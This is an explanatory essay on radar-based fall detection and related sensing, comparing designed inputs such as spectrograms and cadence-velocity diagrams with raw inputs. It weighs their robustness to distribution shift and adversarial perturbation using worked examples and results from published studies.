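# Designed inputs or learned features: which makes deep networks for safety-relevant sensing more robust?

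## Sensor signals, phase and robustness

Engineers who build a deep neural network to classify sensor signals, such as radar echoes, readings from a motion sensor on a wrist, or medical scans, must choose what to feed it. They can use a *raw input*, meaning the sensor's samples or a reversible transform of them, which keeps nearly everything the sensor recorded. Or they can compute a *designed input* with a fixed formula, chosen from knowledge of the task, that leaves out what they think is irrelevant. Researchers disagree about which makes a network more robust, meaning more likely to stay right when people, devices and places change or when somebody tampers with the signal. The disagreement matters most in safety-relevant uses, where a wrong answer can hurt someone.

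Radar-based fall detection illustrates the choice between designed inputs and learned features. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Radar-Based Fall Detection*, cite an official estimate that one in four older adults in the United States falls each year. A small radar on the ceiling works in the dark, takes no pictures and requires no wearable device, but it has to distinguish a fall from somebody sitting down, which is difficult from speed alone. A moving body changes the frequency of the echo in proportion to its speed towards or away from the antenna (the Doppler effect), and *State of the Art of Audio- and Video-Based Solutions for AAL* (2022) points out that both movements produce a large change. Erol and Amin (2016), in *Fall motion detection using combined range and Doppler features*, added distance to separate them. A falling body stretches out over more of the room than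 a sitting one, whose backward movement is limited by the depth of the seat.

*Radar-Based Fall Detection for Assisted Living* (Ratto, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of keeping distance but dropping time from the input, using a simulated radar and animated human figures. One version of the input showed speeds over time. The other kept only the strongest echo of the whole clip for each distance and speed. The same small network scored 99.1% with the first version and 89.4% with the second, where it mistook 16% of the harmless movements for falls. A fall and a vigorous crouch can reach the same top speed, but after a fall the body lies nearly still, and the second version didn't show that. The simulation had no receiver noise, and the test clips showed the same motions as the training clips, so these percentages are unlikely to hold in a real bedroom. The ten-point gap still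 shows how much a network's score can fall when its input omits information the task requires.

### From echo to picture

The radar sends out *chirps*, short tones of rising frequency, and mixes each echo with the outgoing tone. The mixture oscillates faster the farther away the reflecting surface is. The receiver samples it, typically as complex numbers, each with a size (*magnitude*) and an angle (*phase*). Phase is very sensitive to distance. Hu and colleagues derive a phase of 4πd/λ for a surface at distance d, where λ is the wavelength. A surface moving at speed v therefore changes the phase by 4πvT/λ between two chirps sent T seconds apart, and the radar calculates velocity from that change. In the simulation by Ratto and colleagues, λ is 5 mm and T is about 0.41 ms, so an arm moving at 1 m/s changes the phase by roughly 59° from one chirp to the next. Phase at this stage provides the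 velocity measurement, and the dispute concerns phase later in the processing chain.

A Fourier transform rewrites a series of samples as a sum of steady oscillations. It gives the strength of each oscillation, called the magnitude, and the point in the cycle where it starts, called the phase. Applied to the samples of a single chirp, it sorts the echoes by distance. The transform is reversible, so it loses no information. Adding the echoes from all distances into one signal removes the distance information, and with it the cue that Erol and Amin used. Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024) added the echoes this way in *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*.

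This leaves one signal that changes as the person moves. A single Fourier transform of the whole recording would give the velocities in it but not directly show when each occurred. The timing survives in the phases of the transform, in a form that is hard to use, and is lost only if the magnitudes alone are kept. *AI-Powered Non-Contact In-Home Gait Monitoring and Activity Recognition System* (2022) treats it as lost. The usual remedy is the short-time Fourier transform, which cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and transforms each one. Its output is the *Doppler-time map*, with velocity on one axis, time on the other and a complex number in every cell. Czerkawski and colleagues used windows of 64 samples, each overlapping the next by 48, and then resized the map to 128 by 128 cells. Because the windows overlap, an engineer can rebuild the summed signal from the map as it was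 before resizing.

From here many designers take the squared magnitude of every cell. The result is the *spectrogram*, a picture of how strongly each velocity is present at each moment, without the angles. The *cadence-velocity diagram* (CVD) goes a step further: it takes a second Fourier transform along the time axis, separately for each velocity, and again keeps only the magnitude. Seifert, Amin and Zoubir (2018), in *Toward Unobtrusive In-home Gait Analysis Based on Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures*, write it as

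C(ε, k) = | Σₙ S(n, k) · e^(−2πi·nε/L) |

where S is the spectrogram after noise reduction, n counts time steps, k velocities and ε cadences, and L is the length of the transform. One of their walkers produced a peak at a cadence of 0.9 Hz, which fits the nearly six strides in a six-second recording. The CVD keeps how often each velocity recurs and loses when it occurred. That suits walking, which repeats. A fall happens once, so its CVD has no rhythm to show and mainly reflects how long each velocity lasted.

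The gain can be large for repeating movements. In *Subspace Classification of Human Gait Using Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures*, Seifert, Schäfer and colleagues sorted 400 recordings of four people into five walking styles, using a simple nearest-neighbour classifier rather than a deep network. Plain spectrograms gave about 70% accuracy and CVDs about 90%. Spectrograms also reached about 90% when the researchers first cut them to four strides and aligned them in time. The CVD's advantage in this comparison came from removing timing differences, which alignment removed just as well.

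A fixed formula can also introduce errors. *CAST* (2026), which describes a radar system for recognising sign language, warns against taking the second Fourier transform of values in decibels, a logarithmic scale. This creates false peaks at whole multiples of the true cadence, which a network then learns from. However, Seifert, Schäfer and colleagues had computed their CVDs from logarithmic spectrograms and evidently still got usable results.

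### What dropping phase removes

Four samples are enough to show the effect. Take a signal with a single pulse at the start, and a copy that arrives one sample later:

| Signal | Fourier transform | Magnitudes | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0°, 0°, 0°, 0° |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1, −i, −1, i | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0°, −90°, −180°, −270° |

The magnitudes are identical. The delay changes only the phases, which shift by 90° more at each higher frequency. If an engineer keeps only the magnitudes, a network that receives them can neither tell the two signals apart nor make an error because of the delay. This property is called *invariance*, meaning that a given change to the input, here a delay, leaves the output unchanged.

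In real recordings, a delay leaves the Fourier magnitudes only approximately unchanged. They stay exactly the same when whatever leaves the end of the recording re-enters at the beginning, or when the event has silence on both sides. If a delay pushes the last part of a fall out of the recording, the magnitudes change.

The same operation removes more than delay. The signals (2, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0, 0) both have Fourier magnitudes of 3, √5, 1 and √5, although the first weakens, the second strengthens, and no delay turns one into the other. In a CVD that starts from a spectrogram, a velocity that appears suddenly and fades can therefore look the same as one that builds up and stops suddenly. The diagram also discards the relative timing of different velocities, because shifting a single row of the spectrogram in time leaves every magnitude in that row unchanged. These losses matter for classifying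 falls, in which speed rises and then movement stops.

### Two different phases

"Phase" in radar classification can mean two quantities, one of which is the angle in each cell of the complex Doppler-time map. This angle depends on the exact position of the reflecting surface, and at a wavelength of 5 mm a movement of about 0.6 mm changes it by a quarter of a circle. *On Input Formats for Radar Micro-Doppler Signature Processing by Convolutional Neural Networks* (Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues, 2024) states that most networks never receive it. Those that do can receive it in several formats. *Wrapped* phase stays within one full circle, so it jumps whenever the angle passes the end of the range. *Unwrapped* phase keeps counting past the full circle, which avoids the jumps but can produce very large numbers. Real and imaginary parts hold the same information as magnitude and phase together,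 without jumps, but the network must then compute the magnitude.

The other quantity is the phase of the second transform, the one that leads to the CVD. It indicates when the pattern at a given velocity occurs in the recording, for instance whether the leg swings come early or late. Discarding this phase makes the CVD insensitive to delay.

An engineer can discard the angles of the map, the phase of the second transform, or both. The formula of Seifert, Amin and Zoubir discards both, removing the map's angles by squaring before the second transform. Czerkawski and colleagues, in the robustness paper, say that their CVD ignores shifts of "complex oscillatory components" within each velocity row, which suggests that they transformed the complex map directly. If so, the map's angles still influenced their CVD, and only the phase of the second transform was lost. Evidence that the map's angles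 help a classifier is therefore not evidence against discarding the second phase, and good results with the CVD do not show that the map's angles were harmful.

### Shifts, attacks and defences

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Fall detection has an obvious one, because researchers cannot ask frail people to fall and mostly record young volunteers who fall on purpose. *Radar Sensing Technology for Fall Detection Under Near Real-Life Conditions* attributes the lower performance of detectors among older adults to this practice. Testing on a new person can be enough to lower accuracy. Seifert, Amin and Zoubir recognised five walking styles with 93.8% accuracy but expected only about 80% on somebody new. Laboratory accuracy also doesn't measure how often a detector raises false alarms at home. Hu and colleagues list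 two systems that caught every fall when tested on the daily activities of older residents, but one raised two false alarms a week and the other 8.6 a day.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Czerkawski and colleagues added a faint pattern to the Doppler-time map of a person standing up, and their network classified it as picking up an object. The attacker works within a *perturbation budget*, the largest change allowed, measured in a stated norm and a stated representation of the signal. A common norm is the largest change to any single value. Under this norm, equal budgets in the Doppler-time map and the CVD do not allow equally strong attacks, because in an unscaled transform over 128 time steps, changes of 0.1 in every cell of one row of the map can add up to 12.8 in one cell of the CVD.

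*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) is the standard way to search for such a change. The attacker calculates how the network's error responds to each input value, moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the error, and pulls back any value that has left the budget. Then the attacker repeats the procedure, 20 times in the radar experiment. With x₀ as the original input, y as the correct label, ε as the budget and α as the step size, one step reads

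x ← clip( x + α · sign(∇ₓ Loss(x, y)), x₀ − ε, x₀ + ε )

The search needs the network's gradients. An attacker without them can compute examples on a different network and try them on the target, which is called a *transfer attack*. No attack can succeed if the budget is smaller than the *margin*, the distance from an input to the nearest point where the model's decision changes. When the budget is larger, PGD may still miss an attack that would succeed, so accuracy under PGD is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack.

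Small margins often point to *non-robust features*, which are patterns that predict the label on the original data but stop doing so after a small perturbation. For example, if all volunteers start to fall on the same cue, the exact column of the map in which movement begins predicts a fall very well, but it no longer does if a recording starts a few milliseconds later.

Two defences change the training but not the input format. *Augmentation* means training on altered copies of the data so that the network learns to ignore the alteration. For delays, Czerkawski and colleagues stretched each map to 148 columns and cut out 128 of them at varying positions, so each column of shift moved the recording by about 4 to 8 ms. *Adversarial training* uses adversarial examples as training data and generates new ones as the network changes. For a radar classifier, each round contains maps with the faint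 patterns that currently fool it best.

Accuracy under attack and accuracy under ordinary shift are separate measurements, as the four-sample signals show. Delaying (1, 0, 0, 0) by one sample changes two of its values by 1. A network that withstands every change of up to 0.1 per value is therefore not guaranteed to withstand this delay, even though the delay means nothing to a human observer. A network that ignores delays completely may still fail when every value moves by 0.1. Training can also improve one measurement while the other gets worse. In the radar experiment, adversarial training raised one network's accuracy under PGD from 0% to 20% while its accuracy on slightly delayed recordings fell from 76% to 58%, though a second network showed no such loss. Neither measurement covers the other ways in which a new bedroom or a new patient differs from the training data.

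### From handcrafted features to end-to-end learning

Early radar classifiers depended on *handcrafted features*, a few quantities that an expert chose to measure. For gait, these included torso speed, stride rate and the spread of velocities. Among the 74 fall-detection studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, the first passed such features to simple classifiers. Later studies increasingly let convolutional networks find their own patterns in Doppler-time pictures, though fixed formulas still produced those pictures. Full *end-to-end learning* trains one network from raw input to final output. In *Exploring Radar Data Representations in Autonomous Driving*, Yao, Guan and colleagues (2023) name ADCNet, T-FFTRadNet and CubeLearn as models that start from the radar's samples and learn a replacement for conventional signal processing. They say raw samples hold the richest information about an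 object, but they consider such networks suited to closed environments, because the many distractions in open ones lead to mistakes. Designed inputs are still used, such as the CVD in *CAST*.

This history has produced three positions. Czerkawski and colleagues argue that engineers should remove information from the input where they know the task does not need it, because a large network readily learns non-robust features. The opposing view, which Czerkawski and colleagues describe as common practice, is to keep as much information as possible and let the network extract whatever reduces its error. Others would keep the whole signal and build prior knowledge into the network's structure or training.

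## The case for removing information before the network learns

The argument for designed inputs begins with what training does to a large network. It has five premises:

1. Training strengthens any pattern that helps to predict the labels.
2. Some of these patterns are brittle and fail after a small perturbation, or in a different building.
3. A large network has enough capacity to learn the brittle patterns along with the sound ones.
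4. Test recordings from the same source contain the same brittle patterns, so a high test score does not reveal that the network depends on them.
5. A network cannot learn a pattern that is absent from its input.

If engineers know which information carries brittle patterns, they can protect the network by removing that information, even when nobody has noticed a problem.

Radar networks can be prone to *shortcut learning*, in which a network reaches the right answer by a rule that has little to do with the task. Czerkawski and colleagues took a recording of a person picking up an object and shifted the whole Doppler-time map along its velocity axis, which changed the overall speed but not the shape of the movement. As the shift grew, both of their networks came to classify the movement as walking with high confidence. Walkers usually move towards or away from the radar, so overall speed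 predicts walking well, and the networks evidently relied on it more than on the swing of arms and legs. The rule also worked on the test recordings, because they came from the same collection. It would fail for somebody on a treadmill, who walks without moving towards or away from the radar.

Delays changed the networks' outputs most for walking and falling. Czerkawski and colleagues suspect that the networks relied on the moment when movement starts. If so, the networks could miss a person who is already walking when the recording begins.

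### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Much of this reasoning goes back to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, in which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are sensitive to patterns that really do predict the label. Earlier work had tended to treat adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the high dimension of the input or by chance fluctuations in the training data.

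Their definitions cover a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. E stands for the average over the data, and Δ for the set of perturbations δ that the attacker may use. A feature is *useful* if, for some ρ above zero,

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

and *robustly useful* if, for some γ above zero, it still agrees with the label on average when the attacker chooses the worst perturbation for each input:

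E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second even for γ = 0, which means an attacker can make it disagree with the label on average.

An invented sensor with two readings illustrates the definitions. The strong reading is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. The faint reading is always 0.05 times the label. The attacker may change each reading by up to 0.1.

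| Reading | Average of y · f(x) | The same under attack | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.8 | 0.7 | 90% | 90% |
| Faint, scaled to variance 1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 100% | 0% |

Training for accuracy leads the network to rely on the faint reading, and a perfect score on more test data from the same sensor would support that choice. If an engineer removes the faint reading before training, accuracy falls by ten points, but the attack no longer works.

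Ilyas and colleagues then looked for such features in real data. They tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, without changing the training procedure. They started with an adversarially trained network, which should depend mainly on robust features. For each training photograph, they picked another at random and altered it in 1,000 small steps until it produced nearly the same values in the network's last layer before the output. They gave the altered picture the label of the photograph it now matched. The features the robust network uses therefore still predict the label, while the rest of the picture comes from a random photograph and should not predict it.

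The researchers trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The attack budgets of 0.25 and 0.5 are the maximum Euclidean length of the change to the whole image, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Training | Accuracy | Under attack, budget 0.25 | Under attack, budget 0.5 |
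|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, pictures filtered by a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures filtered by an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the data raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2% but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by ten points. This result is the best direct support for removing information, although adversarial training on the original photographs did better on every measure. The filter was itself a trained network, so the experiment doesn't show that an engineer could have chosen what to remove.

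In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. They used PGD to change each photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a new class, then labelled it as that class. For example, a picture of a dog with an invisible perturbation towards "cat" was labelled "cat". Most of the labels in this dataset look wrong to a person. Yet when the new classes were chosen at random, a fresh network trained on the dataset classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

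A small amount of information about the visible content can leak into the randomly relabelled data. The researchers therefore also relabelled the images by a fixed rule, for instance labelling every dog a frog. A network that learned what dogs look like would then answer "frog" for every dog in the test set. Accuracy was still 43.7%. On a nine-class selection from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, accuracy was 87.9% with random relabelling and 64.4% with the fixed rule. Networks can thus learn brittle patterns even when obvious features contradict them.

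### How later work has qualified the idea

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged from the start that adversarial examples can have other causes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how useful the non-robust features are. They extracted these features from CIFAR-10 as Ilyas and colleagues had, but trained networks on them both with labels and by three methods that do not need labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, as a share of the result for the original photographs. In the worst case across the four training methods, robust features kept 0.791 of that result and non-robust features only 0.307. Li and colleagues call the non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning they help under one way of training and lose most of their value under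 others.

This suggests that brittle patterns contain little worth keeping, so designed inputs that remove them should lose little. But it also suggests that a different training method might avoid these patterns without any change to the input.

Results from the filtered dataset have replicated less well than those from the relabelled data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Networks trained on the relabelled data again learned to classify ordinary photographs, with 62.0% and 33.4% accuracy. The network trained on the filtered data reached 42.2% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network still reached 61.6%. Li and colleagues had also found little robustness under a stronger attack than PGD.

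Crawford and colleagues traced the failure to the new network, which had gone back to using non-robust features. They explain that a robust feature can consist of many non-robust ones, and that how a network processes its input determines which features it uses. This limits the fifth premise, because a network that cannot learn an absent pattern can still learn to use the remaining information in a brittle way.

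They also found attacks that use no pattern in the data and instead exploit a blind spot of one particular network. They identified these by checking whether the adversarial example hardly changed the output of four other networks with the same design but different random starting values. By their loosest criterion, blind spots accounted for about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary network at 3/255, and for 0.2% at 8/255. Removing predictive patterns from the input does not directly address these blind spots.

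Another explanation for adversarial vulnerability is how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called *superposition*, but the features then overlap and interfere. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports about twice as much interference in non-robust models as in robust ones. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows, mostly in simplified models, that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but it does not show that superposition is necessary.

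The two explanations may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) used artificial data in which the researchers chose which features were robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the non-robust ones, so it had fewer features to store and less interference between them. A designed input with fewer features might have a similar effect, though the paper's result does not show this directly.

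All of this evidence concerns small perturbations, while much of the worry about sensors concerns new people and places. The non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues keep working on new photographs from the same source, and their definition does not imply that they would fail in a new building. In the radar example, overall speed is too large a feature for a faint perturbation to hide, but it stops predicting walking when the person is on a treadmill. The experiments on photographs therefore support the case against shortcuts only indirectly.

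### Stability to delay and stretching

The case for fixed transforms has a mathematical part that does not depend on adversarial examples. People rarely repeat a movement at exactly the same pace, so a good input should change little when the signal is slightly stretched as well as when it arrives late. Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, made this requirement precise, and Andén and Mallat (2013), in *Deep Scattering Spectrum*, applied it to sound. Let τ(t) be the amount by which the signal is late at time t, so that the altered signal is x(t − τ(t)). If τ is constant, the change is a pure delay. If τ(t) = εt, the signal is stretched by a fraction of about ε. A transform Φ is *stable to deformation* if there is a single constant C such that, for every signal x and every small deformation,

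‖Φ(x) − Φ(x_τ)‖ ≤ C · max |τ′(t)| · ‖x‖

Here x_τ is the altered signal, τ′ is the rate at which the delay changes, and the double bars denote Euclidean length. For a constant delay, τ′ is zero, so the output of a transform that meets the condition exactly can't depend on that delay.

The Fourier magnitude doesn't change when a signal is delayed, but it can change a lot when the signal is slightly stretched. If a hand moves steadily towards a radar at 1 m/s for half a second, and the wavelength is 5 mm, the echo is a 400 Hz tone. If the person makes the same movement 2% more slowly, the echo stretches by 2% and the tone drops by 8 Hz. A half-second tone has a Fourier peak about 2 Hz wide, whatever its frequency, so the old and new peaks hardly overlap. For a body part moving at 0.05 m/s, the tone is 20 Hz and drops by only 0.4 Hz, so the peaks mostly overlap.

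| | Slow part, 0.05 m/s | Hand, 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the echo | 20 Hz | 400 Hz |
| Shift after a 2% stretch | 0.4 Hz | 8 Hz |
| Shift divided by Fourier peak width (2 Hz) | 0.2 | 4 |
| Width of a filter that grows with frequency (frequency ÷ 8) | 2.5 Hz | 50 Hz |
| Shift divided by filter width | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Once two peaks no longer overlap, the distance between the magnitudes is about √2 times the norm of the signal, as it would be for two unrelated tones. The constant C would therefore have to be at least √2/0.02, or about 71. At 4,000 Hz, a stretch of 0.2% causes the same 8 Hz shift, which raises the required C to about 707. The required C grows without limit as the frequency increases, so no constant works for all signals.

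The last two rows of the table show Mallat's remedy, which is to measure the energy in bands whose width is proportional to their frequency. A given stretch then moves every tone by the same fraction of a band. A band around frequency λ has width λ/Q, so that fraction is εQ, here 0.02 × 8 = 0.16.

This instability affects the cadence-velocity diagram too. Andén and Mallat criticise its counterpart in audio, the modulation spectrum, which can also be computed by taking Fourier coefficients over time in each frequency band. In a six-second recording of a walker, a peak in the diagram is about 0.17 Hz wide. If the walker slows by 5%, a rhythm of 0.9 Hz shifts by only 0.045 Hz, but its fifth multiple, at 4.5 Hz, shifts by 0.225 Hz, which is more than the width of a peak. The diagram is therefore sensitive to pace even though it is insensitive to delay.

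Mallat's *scattering transform* aims to ignore delay, tolerate stretching and keep more of the detail. For sound it works as follows:

1. Pass the signal through a bank of *wavelets*, short oscillations that each pick out one band of frequencies. The bands are wider at higher frequencies.
2. Take the modulus, or magnitude, of each output. This drops the phase and leaves an envelope that shows how strong the band is at each moment.
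3. Average each envelope over a window of length T, so that delays much shorter than T have little effect.
4. To recover the rapid changes that averaging removes, such as the onset of a sound, pass each envelope from step 2 through another bank of wavelets, take the modulus again and average.

Written as formulas, with ψ for the wavelets, φ for the averaging window and ⋆ for filtering, the two sets of outputs are

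S₁ = |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ φ and S₂ = ||x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂| ⋆ φ

The calculation resembles a convolutional network with fixed filters. Information is lost mainly in the averaging. The moduli in step 2 can be enough to reconstruct the signal, at least for some families of wavelets, because the wavelet bands overlap. Averaging over a longer window removes more. In speech recordings, S₁ held 94.5% of the energy with a 23 ms window but only 34.9% with a 370 ms window. S₂ held another 53.3% with the longer window.

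The scattering transform satisfies the stability condition, apart from small second-order terms, as long as no part of the signal moves by more than a small fraction of T. In numerical tests, Andén and Mallat found that C is about twice the largest Q. For the hand in the example, that limits the change to roughly 0.32 times the length of the signal, compared with 1.41 for the Fourier magnitude. The transform also cannot amplify added noise, because it never moves two signals farther apart. A network that takes the transform's output as input can still magnify the remaining difference.

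The guarantee also requires the deformation τ to be smooth, and Mallat's proof assumes it has two derivatives. *Stability of the scattering transform for deformations with minimal regularity* (2022) finds that the minimum smoothness needed is about one derivative, but does not settle the borderline case. Gradual changes of pace meet the requirement, but an abrupt interruption of a movement may not.

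Andén and Mallat tested the transform on 1,000 music clips in ten genres, using a support vector machine, a classical classifier. The error was 19.1% with S₁ alone and 10.7% with S₂ added. Their best version, which also tolerated shifts in pitch, had an error of 8.6%, compared with 15.7% for an early deep network trained on spectrograms. Deep networks have changed a lot since 2013, and Andén and Mallat mention statistical problems with this dataset. Still, the result shows that fixed filters could compete with learned ones when there were only 100 clips per class.

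### Practical advantages

Sensor datasets are often small. Czerkawski and colleagues had 1,752 recordings and trained on half of them. A network has to use these recordings and shifted copies of them to learn to ignore delays, and this takes up some of its capacity. The smaller of their two networks became less accurate after training on delayed copies. Ilyas and colleagues cite a simplified mathematical model in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows with the square root of the number of input values. If radar data behaved like this model, training a robust classifier on a smaller input would take fewer recordings.

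When a fixed formula computes the network's input, an engineer can work out which changes to a recording leave that input the same. The result holds for any network that receives the input, even with recordings unlike any in the training set. If a network instead learns to ignore delays through augmentation, the engineer can only test whether it does, and the answer may differ for a movement that the test didn't include.

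Designed inputs are also easier to inspect. Each cell of a cadence-velocity diagram has a stated meaning, so an engineer can compare two recordings and see what information the network had. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of its decisions can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. A readable input only reduces this problem, because the network may still respond to differences between cells that are too faint for anyone to notice.

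### How much to remove

Removing more information eventually lowers accuracy, and edge images are the extreme case. An edge detector marks the pixels where brightness changes sharply and discards everything else, which turns a photograph into a line drawing. Smith (2019), in *A Useful Taxonomy for Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, argues that a network trained on such drawings is highly robust because the drawings no longer contain perturbations too faint to see. People can still recognise many objects from the outlines, but Smith says that the network's accuracy on ordinary images falls because the drawings contain less information for telling the classes apart.

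Smith offers this as a thought experiment, without measurements. The claim about robustness also seems too strong, because an edge detector compares each change in brightness with a threshold. When a change is just below the threshold, a tiny perturbation can turn a blank pixel into an edge. Ilyas and colleagues measured the effect of filtering photographs and found that accuracy fell by ten points, even though the filtered photographs kept far more than outlines. They also mention a version of ImageNet without texture that made networks more resistant to some kinds of image corruption.

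Blurring, noise removal and image compression keep less information than the full photograph but more than a line drawing. Smith concedes that edge images discard many robust features, that blurring leaves non-robust ones in place, and that nobody knows which processing is ideal.

The argument's most doubtful assumption is that engineers know which information is brittle. The non-robust features in photographs look like noise to people, so an expert cannot list them. Experts are more likely to know which ordinary changes, such as a delay, should not affect the answer, and they can remove whatever varies with those changes. Removing what varies with a delay eliminates brittle patterns that depend on exact timing, but it can also eliminate reliable evidence, such as the order of events in a fall.

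The right choice also depends on the task. Andén and Mallat note that ignoring shifts in pitch helps a system recognise words from any speaker but removes information that identifies the speaker. Because they did not know how much of this variation to ignore, they let the classifier learn it from the data. They recommend fixed transforms where designers know the relevant invariances, and learning from examples where the invariances are unknown or the variation is too complex. Czerkawski and colleagues had the same difficulty with overall speed. Removing it might help a network recognise walking on a treadmill, but in most recordings speed is good evidence that somebody is walking. They conclude that whether to remove speed depends on how the designer defines the activity.

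## The case for keeping all the information

Supporters of raw input agree that engineers rarely know which information is brittle, but they conclude that the network should learn what to ignore during training. It can do this if it receives everything the sensor recorded and enough varied examples, whereas no later stage can restore useful information that a formula has already removed. Hannun, Case and colleagues took this view of speech recognition in *Deep Speech* (2014), arguing that their system could learn from data to handle background noise, echoes and differences between speakers without hand-designed components for any of them. In an interview for Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, similarly doubts that anybody can list a set of variables that is sufficient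 for driving well.

### The data processing inequality

The mathematical support for this position comes from information theory. The *mutual information* I(Y; X) measures how much an input X reduces the uncertainty about the label Y, usually in bits. For any fixed transform T,

I(Y; T(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Under the *data processing inequality*, transforming the input can keep or lose information about the label, but it can't add any. No information about the label is lost if the transform is reversible, or if it discards only what has no bearing on the label.

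Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a matching result about errors in two-class problems. The *Bayes classifier* always chooses the label with the highest true probability given the input, so no other classifier makes fewer errors on average. The Bayes classifier for T(X) never makes fewer errors on average than the one for X, because computing T and then classifying the result is itself one way to classify X. With unlimited data and capacity, and training that finds the best classifier, no fixed transform can lower the error.

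The same reasoning applies to attacks on the raw signal. A network that takes raw input can compute T in its first layer, so the most robust classifier of the raw signal is at least as robust as the most robust classifier of T(X). A designed input can improve robustness only because ordinary training fails to find the most robust classifier of the raw signal.

### How a CVD loses the order of movements

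The inequality allows for a loss of information but does not show that one occurs. The cadence-velocity diagram (CVD) does lose information, because delaying any one velocity row leaves the diagram unchanged.

Suppose a Doppler-time map has eight time steps. In one clip, a person loses balance slowly and then drops fast. In another, a person sits down quickly at first and slows before reaching the seat. Both then stay still for four steps.

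| | Slow row | Fast row |
|---|---|---|
| Fall: slow, then fast | 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Sitting down: fast, then slow | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Fourier magnitudes in both clips | 2, 1.85, 1.41, 0.77, 0, 0.77, 1.41, 1.85 | 2, 1.85, 1.41, 0.77, 0, 0.77, 1.41, 1.85 |

The row for zero velocity is also the same in both clips, so the two diagrams are identical. If the clips are equally common, the map provides one bit of information about the label and the CVD provides none. The lowest possible error is therefore 0% with the map and 50% with the CVD, for any network and any number of training recordings.

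To make a network ignore when a recording starts, a designer needs to remove only one number, the delay of the whole map. But a CVD of a map with 128 velocity rows removes 128 delays, one for each row.

Real movements fill many rows and rarely differ only in their order, so the loss is usually partial. It can still be large when an input doesn't show timing. For *Radar-based Human Activities Classification with Complex-valued Neural Networks*, Yang, Guendel and colleagues (2022) recorded 15 volunteers performing nine activities, including two kinds of fall. Using magnitudes only, their largest network scored 91.1% on maps of distance over time and 87.0% on spectrograms, but 65.9% on maps of distance and velocity, which don't directly show when anything happened.

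Average accuracy can hide a loss that affects a rare, dangerous case. Suppose that out of every 1,000 clips, one shows the fall from the example and 20 show the harmless movement with the same CVD. Given only the CVD, the most accurate classifier labels all 21 clips as harmless. It misses every such fall, but its overall accuracy drops by only 0.1 percentage points.

A designed input can also hide a failing sensor. If a software fault stores the map from the wrong starting column, the end of a movement comes before its beginning, but the CVD stays the same. The network still classifies the movement correctly, which is an advantage, but nobody could discover the fault from the CVD. Engineers can avoid this problem by running a separate fault check on the raw signal.

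### What the inequality does not cover

The Bayes classifier knows the true probabilities, whereas a network has to estimate them from limited data. Turgeman and Tirer prove that processing can then help. In their model, each of two equally common classes is a round Gaussian cloud of points in d dimensions. The clouds have centres μ and −μ and the same spread σ in every direction. A classifier averages the N training examples of each class and assigns a new point to the nearer average. Its error is approximately

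Q( √S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4S·N²)) )

where S = ‖μ‖²/σ² measures how well the classes separate, and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The terms with N reflect errors in the two averages, and they vanish as N grows. If a linear transform reduces the points to k dimensions without shortening μ, the same formula applies with k in place of d. The error is then lower for every finite N.

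The formula gives these error rates for d = 2,000, k = 1,000 and S = 2.25. The last column is for a transform that shortens μ by a fifth, removing some of the evidence along with the noise.

| Examples per class | All 2,000 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions, μ intact | 1,000 dimensions, μ a fifth shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.1% | 20.2% | 28.6% |
| 1,000 | 10.6% | 8.8% | 15.1% |
| 10,000 | 7.1% | 6.9% | 11.9% |
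| Unlimited | 6.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% |

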